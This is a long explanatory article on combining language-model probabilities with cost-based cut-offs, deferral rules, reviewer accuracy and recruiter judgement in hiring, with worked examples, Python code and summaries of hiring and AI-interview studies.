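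Hiring software can have the same problem, because a model asked only to shortlist or reject applicants has to set its own cut-off. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) offers a way to separate losses caused by inaccurate probabilities from those caused by the model weighing errors differently from its user. Better evidence helps reduce the first kind of loss, but the second calls for a different cut-off.

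If a firm wants a decision from a model, it should state both costs. A strong model may handle them well, and Kudum and colleagues accept that a single prompt could work if it passes the same tests as a pipeline. It is still a better default for the model to estimate the probabilities and the firm to apply the cut-off, because this doesn't depend on how well a particular model follows a cost rule. The firm knows which cut-off it applied, can correct the probabilities with past outcomes, and can reuse them for a decision with different costs.

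Costs can carry information about the job, a difficulty for separation that none of these experiments covers. A bad hire may be expensive because the post involves running a hospital ward alone at night, and fewer applicants are suitable for such a post. A model that lowers its probability that an applicant is suitable after reading about the expense could be responding sensibly. The firm can avoid this ambiguity by describing the duties and the required standard in the prompt and leaving out what a mistake would cost.

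The principle also assumes that the evidence is fixed. A model that can run tests or search for more information needs some information about the stakes to decide how much checking to do. The firm can instead set the amount of checking in advance and ask for the final probability without mentioning costs.

### From patches and records to applicants

None of these studies followed people who were hired, so an employer can't use their figures as estimates. In the code-review study, half of the patches were bad by design, and the losses depend heavily on that share. An employer may have one suitable applicant in five. The study also used a test run to identify the bad patches, while an employer may have only a supervisor's opinion of who was suitable. The shift in probabilities is more likely to carry over to hiring, because the researchers measured it by changing the costs for the same patch,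 which doesn't require a realistic share of bad patches.

The small-model study is closer to hiring in that many of its records describe people and what they went on to do. But its descriptions contain a handful of facts, while a CV is long and written to persuade. Castleman and colleagues also expect many applicants for a popular post to be close to the decision boundary, where a small shift in probability can reverse the result.

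In the five-band example, if stating the costs in the prompt lowered the top band's probability from 0.90 to 0.83, the firm would make no offers, and its loss would rise from 168 to 200. If stating them raised the 0.05 band's probability to 0.10, the firm would hold 200 more interviews, and its loss at the CV screen would rise from 420 to 520.

An employer can check its own system without waiting to see how any candidate performs. Using a sample of old CVs, the employer asks the model for each probability twice with the same prompt, then once more with the costs added. If adding the costs changes the probabilities more than repeating the prompt does, the probabilities from prompts that state the costs aren't safe to use.

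### One applicant, from prompt to decision

Suppose the firm wants to decide about one applicant. It starts by defining the outcome and writing a prompt that mentions only the evidence:

```text
Job description: [text]
CV: [text]

An applicant is suitable if, one year after starting this job,
their supervisor would rate their work as meeting the standard
in the job description.

How likely is it that this applicant is suitable? Weigh the
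evidence for and against, then finish with one number from 0 to 1.
```

The prompt leaves out the costs and the cut-off. It also leaves out whether the firm is choosing people to interview or to hire, because that would hint at the costs.

The firm sends the prompt five times, each in a new conversation, and averages the answers, because the probability a model gives depends partly on the reasoning it happens to produce. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined, the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation between answers about the same case. Here the answers are 0.62, 0.70, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.68, which average 0.68.

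Code then corrects the average with Platt scaling. The firm has already fitted the intercept a and slope b on past candidates with known outcomes, using averages from the same model and prompt. Suppose a is −0.9 and b is 0.8.

```python
from math import exp, log

def decide(answers, a, b, c_fp, c_fn):
    p = sum(answers) / len(answers)
    p = min(max(p, 0.001), 0.999)       # avoids log(0)
    log_odds = a + b * log(p / (1 - p))
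    p = 1 / (1 + exp(-log_odds))        # corrected probability
    cutoff = c_fp / (c_fp + c_fn)
    return round(p, 2), "accept" if p >= cutoff else "reject"

answers = [0.62, 0.70, 0.66, 0.74, 0.68]
decide(answers, -0.9, 0.8, c_fp=1, c_fn=9)   # interview: 0.43, accept
decide(answers, -0.9, 0.8, c_fp=5, c_fn=1)   # job offer: 0.43, reject
```

A probability of 0.68 has log-odds of 0.75, which the correction changes to 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.30, a probability of 0.43. The expected loss is 0.57 × 1 = 0.57 for interviewing the applicant and 0.43 × 9 = 3.87 for turning her away at the CV screen, so she gets an interview. If the choice were whether to offer her the job on this evidence alone, the expected loss would be 0.57 × 5 = 2.85 for offering it and 0.43 for rejecting her.

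The function has no default costs, so Python raises an error if someone leaves one out. If the firm later decides that a bad hire is only as bad as a lost applicant, it can change `c_fp` from 5 to 1 without asking the model again. The cut-off for an offer then falls to 0.5, which is still above 0.43.

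## When should a case go to a person or a further test?

The applicant in the last example had a 0.43 probability of being suitable, which was too low for a job offer. Instead of rejecting her, the firm could defer the decision to learn more, either by sending her case to a person or by giving her a further test. Deferring has a cost, r, which covers the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. Apart from any reviews the law requires, the firm should defer when r is less than the loss it expects to avoid by doing so.

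### Chow's rule

Some printed characters are too worn for a machine to recognise. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated character recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory and allowed the machine to decline to name a character. Later researchers call this the "reject option". The term is confusing in hiring, because "reject" here means that the machine declines to decide, not that it turns down the applicant.

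Suppose a review always gives the right answer. Deferring then costs r whether or not the applicant is suitable. Rejecting her has an expected loss of p × c_FN, and accepting her has one of (1−p) × c_FP. Deferring is at least as good as either when

r/c_FN ≤ p ≤ 1 − r/c_FP

If both errors cost 1, the range runs from r to 1 − r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule in this form. With r = 0.2, the firm would review everyone whose probability is between 0.2 and 0.8.

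For the job offer, suppose a review counts as a loss of 0.3, where losing a suitable applicant counts as 1. The range is then 0.30 to 0.94, so the applicant at 0.43 should get a review, and so should the 200 people in the top two bands of the five-band example. Their reviews add 60 to the total loss, and losing the 62 suitable people in the other bands adds 62. The total falls from 168 to 122.

The top band is above the hiring cut-off of 0.833, but hiring one of these people without a review has an expected loss of 0.5. A review lowers the expected loss by 0.20 for each of them and by 0.25 for each person in the 0.55 band. If the firm could review only 120 people, it should review those in the 0.55 band.

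The range narrows around the cut-off as reviews become more expensive. It disappears when r is greater than

c_FP × c_FN / (c_FP + c_FN)

This limit is 0.833 for the job offer. At the CV screen it is 0.9 wasted interviews, but the same review would cost 2.7. The firm should therefore never use the review at that stage, because an ordinary interview is a cheaper way to learn more.

Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, derives an equivalent limit for cost tables that include gains from correct decisions. He tested the rule with a neural network that diagnosed diabetes, giving deferral a fixed cost and no credit for a correct diagnosis later. Deferral was worthwhile under only three of his seven cost tables, those with the highest error costs. Under the most extreme of these, the network deferred 70% of the patients with diabetes and 57% of the healthy ones.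 The average result improved from −40.0 to −26.1, though the test set had only about 77 patients.

### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Real reviewers make errors too. Let s be the share of suitable applicants whom the reviewer accepts, and q the share of unsuitable applicants whom the reviewer rejects. The expected loss of deferring is now

r + p(1−s) × c_FN + (1−p)(1−q) × c_FP

Comparing this with the expected losses of rejecting and accepting gives the new limits:

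lower limit = (r + (1−q) × c_FP) / (s × c_FN + (1−q) × c_FP)

upper limit = (q × c_FP − r) / (q × c_FP + (1−s) × c_FN)

Medicine has used such limits for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) calls them the "testing" threshold and the "test-treatment" threshold. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the formulas in the form used here, with the cost and harm of the test in place of r.

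The table applies them to the job offer, with r still at 0.3 and a reviewer who is equally accurate with suitable and unsuitable applicants.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Range to review | People reviewed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30–0.94 | 200 | 122 |
| 95% | 0.46–0.93 | 200 | 144 |
| 90% | 0.57–0.91 | 80 | 163 |
| 80% | 0.72–0.88 | 0 | 168 |
| Below 68% | none | 0 | 168 |

Wrongly assuming that a reviewer is perfect can increase losses. If the firm sent the same 200 people to a reviewer with 80% accuracy, its total loss would be 212, compared with 200 if it hired nobody.

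A structured interview has an estimated validity of only 0.42. If half the candidates are suitable and performance follows a bell curve, an interview with that validity classifies about 64% of them correctly, which is short of 68%. It would be worth using for a job offer only if it cost less than about 0.23. For reviews to be worth their cost, a firm may therefore need cheaper reviews, or reviewers with more information than one interview provides.

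The formulas also assume that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the model's, but a reviewer who only rereads the CV is likely to repeat some of the model's mistakes. The formulas don't cover how the reviewer should use the model's probability if the firm shows it to them.

### Would any result change the decision?

A review is one way to get information. The value of information is how much the expected loss falls when the firm sees a result before it decides, not counting the cost of getting that result. If the firm would take the same action whatever the result, this value is zero.

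*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, an introduction for doctors, gives the example of a patient with typical angina, a kind of chest pain, who has a 0.90 probability of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test would raise the probability to 0.98 and a normal one would lower it to 0.76. Most doctors would start treatment even at 0.76, so the test can't affect that decision.

The work test from the earlier examples, which 90% of suitable and 30% of unsuitable applicants pass, also wouldn't change the firm's decision to reject someone in the 0.55 band. A pass raises her probability of being suitable to 0.79, which is still below the cut-off for an offer, so the firm shouldn't pay anything for the test.

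For someone in the top band, failing the test lowers the probability that she is suitable from 0.90 to 0.56, and the firm would no longer hire her. Out of 100 such people, 16 would fail, of whom 9 are suitable and 7 are not. Hiring these 16 would produce a loss of 35, and rejecting them a loss of 9, so the test reduces the loss by 26 per 100 people, or 0.26 each. The test is therefore more useful for the applicants the model is surer about. Uncertainty about an applicant justifies a test only if the result could change the decision.

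Researchers apply the same comparison to software that passes some cases to an expert, either a person or another model. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting the expert is worthwhile only when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the fee. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds the choice of what extra information to buy for the expert. An expert who would be a poor choice unaided can become the best one if the information reduces the loss by enough to cover its price. For example, an employer might find a review worthwhile only if the reviewer gets a sample of the applicant's work.

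### Several tests in a row

Two tests can be worth using together even when neither is worth using alone. Suppose the work test costs 0.1 and a reviewer with 90% accuracy costs 0.3. For someone in the 0.55 band, the work test alone saves nothing, and the review alone saves 0.27, which is less than it costs. If the firm reviews only those who pass the work test and hires only those who also pass the review, it saves 0.38 per person. The two tests together cost an average of 0.29 per person, because the 37% of the band who fail the work test are not reviewed.

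Reversing the order would produce the same hires but cost 0.35 per person, since everyone would have the expensive review. Böttcher and Felder show that the order of two tests affects their expected cost but not the information they provide. When an applicant has to pass both, a test is better to put first if it is cheap and few people pass it.

These figures assume that the tests err independently, so that an unsuitable person who passes one is no more likely than other unsuitable people to pass the next. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* warns that people seldom check this assumption in medicine. It is doubtful when both tests are interviews, because a charming but unsuitable applicant may well impress both interviewers.

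An employer can decide after each test whether to hire a candidate, reject her or test her again, as in *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019). In that paper's model, every pass multiplies her odds of being suitable by the same factor and every fail divides them by it, so her log-odds move up and down in equal steps. The employer hires her when her probability of being suitable reaches the required level and rejects her when it falls below the base rate, because a new applicant would then be a better prospect.

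Suppose 20% of applicants are suitable and each test is right 80% of the time. An applicant's odds of being suitable start at 1 to 4, and each pass multiplies them by 4, so she needs three more passes than fails to get above the cut-off for an offer. She is rejected as soon as her fails outnumber her passes. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants, calculated with the formulas for a gambler's chance of ruin, alongside the results of giving everyone three tests and hiring those who pass all three.

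| Policy | Tests used | Suitable people hired | Unsuitable people hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide after each test | about 1,940 | 151 | 9 |
| Three tests for everyone | 3,000 | 102 | 6 |

About 94% of the people hired are suitable under both policies, but deciding after each test finds 50% more suitable people with a third fewer tests. It saves tests by rejecting most unsuitable applicants early, and it can still hire someone who fails one test after passing others.

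The policy still rejects a quarter of the suitable applicants, most of them after a single failed test. This makes sense only if there are always more applicants to test, as Cohen and colleagues assume. An employer looking for a rare skill should keep testing people whose probability of being suitable is below the base rate.

Suitable applicants are also less likely to be hired if the tests measure their skill less accurately. If the tests were right only 70% of the time for one group, the employer would hire 58% of that group's suitable applicants instead of 75%. The employer could bring the two rates together by rejecting people in that group less readily, but it would then have to give them more tests.

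Language models could make further tests cheap. In *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026), GPT-5 interviewed 180 simulated applicants and updated its estimates of their abilities after each of 12 answers. The average update shrank to about a third of its initial size, though this doesn't show that the final estimates were right. By the end, the system identified which of six ability profiles an applicant had in 76.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% from the CV alone. This gap overstates what an interview would add in practice, because the study paired every CV with all six profiles. The CVs therefore contained no information about the profile, and 16.7% is the accuracy of a one-in-six guess.

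### Does the model's uncertainty find its errors?

Deferral saves money only if the firm reviews the right cases. In the job offer example, reviewing 200 of the 1,000 applicants at random would cost 60 but avoid an average loss of only 34, even with a perfect reviewer. The total loss would rise from 168 to 194 instead of falling to 122.

Chow's rule picks the right cases if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and deferrals when the probabilities contain errors. In the earlier case, only 80% of the top band are suitable. If the model gives them a probability of 0.90, the firm reviews them anyway and the mistake does no harm. If the model is more confident and gives them 0.95, they are above the upper limit of 0.94, so the firm hires all 80 without a review that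 could have caught the mistake. The 16 bad hires cost it 80, while the reviews would have cost 24.

A study of kidney transplants found that uncertainty partly tracked errors. In the United States, patients normally get offers of a donated kidney in a fixed order of priority. A kidney that many patients turn down may become unusable, but offering it out of order is unfair to those higher on the list. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate*, used past records to predict whether a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They treated an unnecessary departure from the order as half as bad as keeping to the order with a hard-to-place kidney, so keeping to the order has the lower expected loss when the predicted probability of acceptance is above 2/3.

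Two models made of simple rules each gave a 99% interval for the probability. A model recommended an action only if its whole interval was on one side of the cut-off. The system deferred a kidney if neither model made a recommendation or the two disagreed.

| Recommendations | Share of 21,574 kidneys | Accuracy of a more complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, same action | 79.4% | 85.3% |
| One model only | 14.2% | about 66% |
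| None, or conflicting (deferred) | 6.5% | 70.4% |

The study used the more complex model in place of human reviewers, so it doesn't show how well people would have handled the deferred kidneys. These were clearly harder to judge than the ones on which both simple models agreed, but the hardest were those with only one recommendation, which the system decided itself. Judging from the accuracy figures, the deferred 6.5% of kidneys contained about 10% of the complex model's errors. Also deferring those with one recommendation would have covered about 37% of the errors while deferring 21% of the kidneys in total.

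This system defers for a different reason from Chow's rule. If ample data put a kidney's probability at 0.70, the system would decide, even though 0.70 is close enough to the cut-off that a low-cost review might be worthwhile. If thin data gave an interval from 0.40 to 0.80, it would defer. Deferring is a sensible precaution when data are scarce, but the system's rule leaves out the cost of review, so it can't be used to judge whether a 6.5% deferral rate is too high or too low.

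A test on synthetic CVs found no link between uncertainty and error, measured as disagreement with a larger model. In *CreateScore*, Roy (2026) had a small language model check CVs for data-science jobs against five requirements. A hand-built statistical network rated the uncertainty of each decision, and the most uncertain ones went to a model 15 times as large. For 61 test candidates, 68 of 305 decisions went to the larger model. The small model disagreed with it on 16.2% of these and on 19.4% of the decisions the small model kept. The AUC for predicting disagreement from uncertainty was 0.47 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.56), where 0.5 is chance.

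The system used 65.2% fewer of the large model's tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) than if it had sent that model every decision. But sending the same number of decisions, chosen at random, would probably have saved about as much and found as many disagreements. Roy suggests, but has not tested, that the network measured how predictable a requirement was among people with similar backgrounds, rather than whether the small model had read a particular CV correctly. The large model may also be wrong, so disagreement with it is only a rough measure of error.

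Another possible sign of error is a decision that changes when the wording does. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested this on interview answers, each written in three ways meant to have the same content. If the three versions did not all lead to the same recommendation, to advance the candidate or not, a stability check deferred all three. In the final test, the check deferred 11 recommendations that the system would otherwise have made, ten of which agreed with the reference judgements. Those ten came from five answers for which two versions led to "advance" and the other to "defer".

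Only 8 of the 195 recommendations had disagreed with the reference before the check, so almost any check would mostly have stopped good ones, as this one did in 10 out of 11 cases. The check is better judged by comparing the loss from the reviews with the loss they prevent. With the job offer's losses and a perfect reviewer, 11 reviews add a loss of 3.3, and the one wrong "advance" among them would have added 5 if it had led to a bad hire. In an earlier round, 11 of the 26 recommendations that the check deferred had disagreed with the reference, compared with 26 of 192 overall, far more than chance would produce.

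Results from real interviews could be quite different. A language model wrote all the answers, and the reference judgements came mostly from AI, largely from the same family of models. The study followed no real candidates, and nobody reviewed the deferred cases.

Deferral needs an uncertainty measure that is higher where the model is more often wrong, and an employer has to check this for its own system. The employer can mix the deferred cases with a random sample of those the model would have decided alone, then send them to reviewers without saying which are which. If the reviewers are reliable and find errors as often in the sample as in the deferred cases, the uncertainty measure isn't helping.

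The error rate that justifies a review depends on the costs. At the job offer, with a perfect reviewer and r = 0.3, it is worth reviewing a group the model would hire if more than 6% of them are unsuitable, and a group it would reject if more than 30% are suitable.

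## How should a recruiter's judgement be combined with the model's probability?

When a firm sends a case to a recruiter, it can use Bayes' theorem to combine the recruiter's opinion with the model's probability. The opinion has a likelihood ratio, like any other evidence, so the firm can multiply the model's odds by that ratio before applying the cut-off.

The model gives a job applicant a 0.55 probability of being suitable, which is odds of 1.22. A recruiter then interviews her and is impressed. Suitable applicants impress the recruiter five times as often as unsuitable ones, so the odds rise to 6.1 and the probability to 0.86. This is above the cut-off of 0.833, so the firm should hire her. If suitable applicants impressed the recruiter only twice as often as unsuitable ones, her probability would be 0.71, and hiring her would have an expected loss of 1.45, against 0.71 for rejecting her.

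The recruiter says the same thing in both cases, so the firm has to know how much her opinion is worth.

### Counting the CV twice

A low ratio usually arises because the recruiter has relied on the CV that the model has already processed. The correct ratio compares suitable and unsuitable applicants *who have the same model score*. A ratio calculated over all applicants can be far too high.

Suppose a recruiter judges CVs exactly as well as the model does and is impressed by everyone in the top two bands of the five-band example. She is impressed by 69% of suitable applicants and 7.75% of unsuitable ones, a ratio of 8.9. But she is impressed by everyone in the 0.55 band, so within that band her opinion gives no further information and the correct ratio is 1. A firm that multiplied the odds by 8.9 would raise these applicants' probability from 0.55 to 0.92 and hire all 120, increasing its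 total loss from 168 to 372.

This mistake is called double counting. It is hard to notice because a recruiter who agrees with the model seems to confirm the model's probability. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives conditions under which a person and a model together do better than either alone, and the correlation between their errors is central to those conditions.

Double counting can also occur when a recruiter sees the model's score before the interview, because the score may influence her impression of the candidate. The firm should therefore ask her to record her rating before it shows her the score. The firm can still tell her before the interview which claims on the CV to check.

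### Estimating what the recruiter adds

A firm can estimate the ratio from past applicants with similar scores. The table shows three possible records for the 120 people in the 0.55 band, of whom 66 are suitable and 54 are not.

| Basis of the recruiter's impression | Suitable people who impressed | Unsuitable people who impressed | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a good impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
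| Interview with new questions | 55 | 9 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Mostly the CV | 44 | 18 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Only the CV | 66 | 54 | 1 | 0.55 |

Even the first interview helps only a little in deciding whether to make a job offer. Hiring the 64 people who impressed and rejecting the rest gives a loss of 56, from 9 bad hires at 5 each and 11 good candidates rejected at 1 each. Rejecting the whole band gives a loss of 66. The interviews reduce the loss by about 0.08 each, because a good interview has a likelihood ratio of 5, only slightly above the 4.1 needed to justify hiring someone in this band.

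The estimates are also uncertain. With 120 people, the 95% interval around the ratio of 5 runs from about 2.7 to 9.2, so the true ratio could well be too low to justify an offer. Few firms have 120 comparable cases for each recruiter and band.

A combined model makes better use of a small record because it learns from all the bands at once. If recruiters rate applicants from 1 to 5, the firm can extend Platt scaling with one more term:

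log-odds = a + b × model's log-odds + c × recruiter's rating

Suppose the best fit to past outcomes has a = −1.2, b = 0.9 and c = 0.4. Each extra point in the recruiter's rating multiplies the odds by about 1.5. An applicant with a model probability of 0.55 and the top rating has a combined probability of 0.73, so she doesn't get an offer. If the ratings mostly repeat information already reflected in the model's probability, the fitted c will be close to zero, which guards against double counting.

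Both methods need outcomes for people who made poor impressions as well as good ones. They also cover only ordinary impressions, but a recruiter sometimes learns something that no rating can express, such as that a certificate is forged. The firm should let her act on what she learned and ask her to write it down.

### When recruiters do the combining

Firms often leave recruiters to combine their own judgement with the model's output. They may show the recruiter a score beside the file, let her overrule any recommendation, or give her a label such as "recommended" without a probability.

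A recruiter who sees only a label can't tell which applicants to reject after a poor interview. With a cut-off of 0.833, "recommended" covers applicants with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.99. A poor interview with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 lowers the first probability to 0.64 but the second only to 0.97, so she should reject the first applicant and hire the second, even though both had the same label.

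A recruiter who sees the probability may give it too little weight. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) cites studies in which people responded too weakly to AI predictions in radiology and fact-checking. A recruiter may also give the probability too much weight. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua on recruiters who relied too heavily on AI ("falling asleep at the wheel"). Experienced recruiters benefited more from a lower-quality AI, and with a better one they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

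Recruiters may also disagree, without anyone noticing, about how much worse a bad hire is than a lost applicant. Suppose two of them agree that an applicant has a 0.71 probability of being suitable. One considers a bad hire twice as bad as a lost applicant, so her cut-off is 0.667 and she accepts. The other uses the firm's ratio of 5, which gives a cut-off of 0.833, and rejects. Someone reading the file would wrongly conclude that they disagree about the applicant. If the firm collects ratings and applies one cut-off in code, the two recruiters' ratings lead to the same decision.

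### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52) than the better of people alone and AI alone.

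AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each step. The results also vary greatly between experiments. Still, the pattern matches the authors' 2024 review, which covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different studies.

That earlier review found that the result of pairing a person with an AI depended on which was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that pairs did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was better, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the review in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The pair therefore got four fewer cases right per hundred than the AI alone.

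The people may still have known something useful despite these losses. A good rule for combining two opinions can't do worse on average than the better one, since it could always ignore the other. The losses must therefore come largely from how people weighed the AI's advice against their own view, and a fitted formula is meant to do that weighing for them.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the experiments differed in other ways. But it is consistent with the arithmetic of double counting, because people who do a different part are more likely to contribute new evidence.

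### Managers who overruled a job test

The best-known evidence on overrides in hiring predates language models. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for similar low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked.

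Turnover was a serious problem for these firms because the median worker stayed 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. Locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Testing lengthened the time people stayed by about 25%.

They then looked at what happened when managers went against the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. To allow for differences between applicant pools, they divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number that manager could have made. The resulting rate averaged 22%.

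A manager may make an exception because she knows something the test missed, or because she is biased or mistaken. Among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires who stayed 6% to 7% less time, which suggests that knowledge is not the only reason. If it were, managers who made more exceptions should have made better hires. The benefit of testing was about 25% at the average location, but only about 9% at one whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher.

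One objection is that the green applicants whom managers passed over may have been unusually weak. The researchers checked this by looking at applicants who were passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4% and could easily be due to chance.

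Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for better work. The data included output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and that output was no higher under managers who made more exceptions.

Some doubts remain because nobody assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions. The data also didn't include job offers, so managers may sometimes have hired yellow applicants because green applicants had declined offers. The jobs were simple, and the managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's private knowledge to be worth more in complex jobs.

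The results also don't show that managers' impressions were worthless. If a manager's rating has a likelihood ratio of 2 but she treats it as 5, she will make too many exceptions even though her rating is informative. Weighting her rating by its measured likelihood ratio would keep that information, whereas banning exceptions would discard it.

### AI that collects evidence

The test in that study scored applicants, but AI can also gather new evidence, for example by interviewing people who would never have reached a human interviewer. An interview can add to what the CV shows, whereas another score for the same CV may add very little.

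*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with an AI that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and reports on their skills. In the first, 4,323 people applied for four technical jobs and 1,108 completed the interview. The researchers split them at random into two groups. Recruiters shortlisted people from one group using the CV and a keyword-based CV score, and from the other using the AI's report as well. Hiring managers then interviewed the people on both shortlists without knowing which list each person came from.

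The pass rate was 46% for finalists chosen with the report and 29% for the others. The difference is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5. With only 140 finalists, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. Each recruiter also worked with only one kind of file, so differences between recruiters could explain some of the gap.

The report seems to have helped by checking claims on CVs. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their CV but, according to the AI, showed no proficiency in it. An independent developer who read 60 transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's skill judgements.

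The second experiment used the interview in a normal hiring process for one junior job with 34,493 applicants. Each group's recruiters chose 35 finalists. Finalists from the group invited to the AI interview passed 20.0 percentage points more often, but the standard error was 11.8, so this result alone could be due to chance. It also combines the effect of better information with the effect of a changed applicant pool, because 75% of those invited never completed the interview.

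In practice, recruiters ignored applicants who dropped out. That may do little harm to a firm filling 35 interview slots from thousands of applicants, but it would do serious harm to a firm with few suitable ones. If three-quarters of the 200 suitable people in the five-band example dropped out, the firm would lose 150 of them before anyone had judged them. Dropping out was also a poor guide to ability. Once the researchers allowed for the CV and other known facts, an applicant's predicted chance of passing didn't help explain who dropped out. Dropping out seemed to have more to do with how actively people were looking for a job.

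Other applicants may react differently. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied recorded interviews that an AI assesses. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, requiring such an interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53% and particularly deterred women and the most qualified people.

Two of the researchers behind the first pair of experiments work for micro1, which makes the interviewer. The experiments also measured whether candidates passed another interview, not how well they did the job.

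### Seventy thousand job interviews

Jabarian and Henkel tracked new hires for at least a month, working with a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Zhao and Wei report that the study's main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a person or the AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

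Of the applicants whom the AI interviewed, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of the others, an increase of 12%. The share of all applicants who started work rose by 18%, and the share still employed after a month rose by 17%. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about 60% of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality.

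The recruiters who made more offers seem to have found more suitable applicants without taking on a larger share of unsuitable ones. If they had only lowered their cut-off, the extra hires should have been weaker, and fewer of those who accepted an offer should have stayed. But those who accepted were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), a newer version of the paper, also finds no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

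In the transcripts, the AI covered more topics and drew out more of the kinds of answers that had predicted offers in human interviews, which may explain the benefit. But recruiters in the human condition judged only interviews they had conducted themselves, while in the AI condition they judged interviews they had taken no part in. Some of the benefit could therefore come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a firm could do without AI.

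Recruiters also weighed the evidence differently when the AI had conducted the interview. They gave these applicants higher interview scores, mostly by giving medium scores in place of low ones. When deciding on offers, they put less weight on those scores and more on the language test. This may have been sensible, since scores that bunch together are less useful for telling applicants apart. Fitting a model to later job performance could show whether the weights were right.

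The AI interviews also had drawbacks. Technical problems affected 7% of them, and 5% of applicants ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to an AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the recruitment firm.

### Recruiters with a list of suggestions

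At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, an AI suggests 100 candidates for each vacancy from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can look through the list before they search for themselves, or skip it. Kaya and Bogers compared the results for 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

Gender balance here is the rate at which recruiters contacted women divided by the rate for men, so a value of 1 means equal rates.

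| How candidates were chosen | Women's contact rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiter, list skipped | 0.813 |
| AI's top suggestions, if contacted automatically | 0.699 |
| Recruiter, list used | 0.854 |

The last figure is higher than the other two. If using the list had simply pulled recruiters towards the AI's choices, it should lie between them. The most balanced group, at 0.876, was the candidates whom recruiters found in their own searches after looking at the list. Seeing the suggestions may have changed what recruiters searched for.

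The vacancies could also explain part of the difference, because recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to the industry and how hard the post was to fill. The AI's top suggestions were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.710). Jobindex also doesn't know who got the jobs, so the study can't show whether the combination found better candidates.

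### At which costs is each decision-maker better?

Whether a firm should rely on its recruiters, its model or both can depend on how much loss each type of error causes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding the ratios between these losses at which each option is better. The method works even though nobody knows how rejected people would have turned out.

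A firm can use it by showing recruiters the model's probability for a random half of applicants. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each half, with these results:

| | Suitable people hired | Unsuitable people hired |
|---|---|---|
| Probability hidden | 60 | 10 |
| Probability shown | 75 | 14 |

The firm doesn't know how many suitable people it turned away in either half. But because it split the applicants at random, both halves should contain about the same number of suitable people. Hiring 15 more of them therefore means wrongly rejecting 15 fewer. Against this, the firm made four more bad hires. Showing the probability is better if four bad hires cost less than 15 lost applicants, which means a cost ratio below 3.75. At the ratio of 5 used for job offers, the recruiters did better without it. (With real data, chance would leave a range of ratios around 3.75 where the firm couldn't tell.)

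Testing how the model would do alone is harder, because it might accept people the recruiters rejected, whose outcomes are unknown. The method then calculates the best and worst cases. One option is judged better only if it does better even in its worst case. Otherwise, the comparison is inconclusive.

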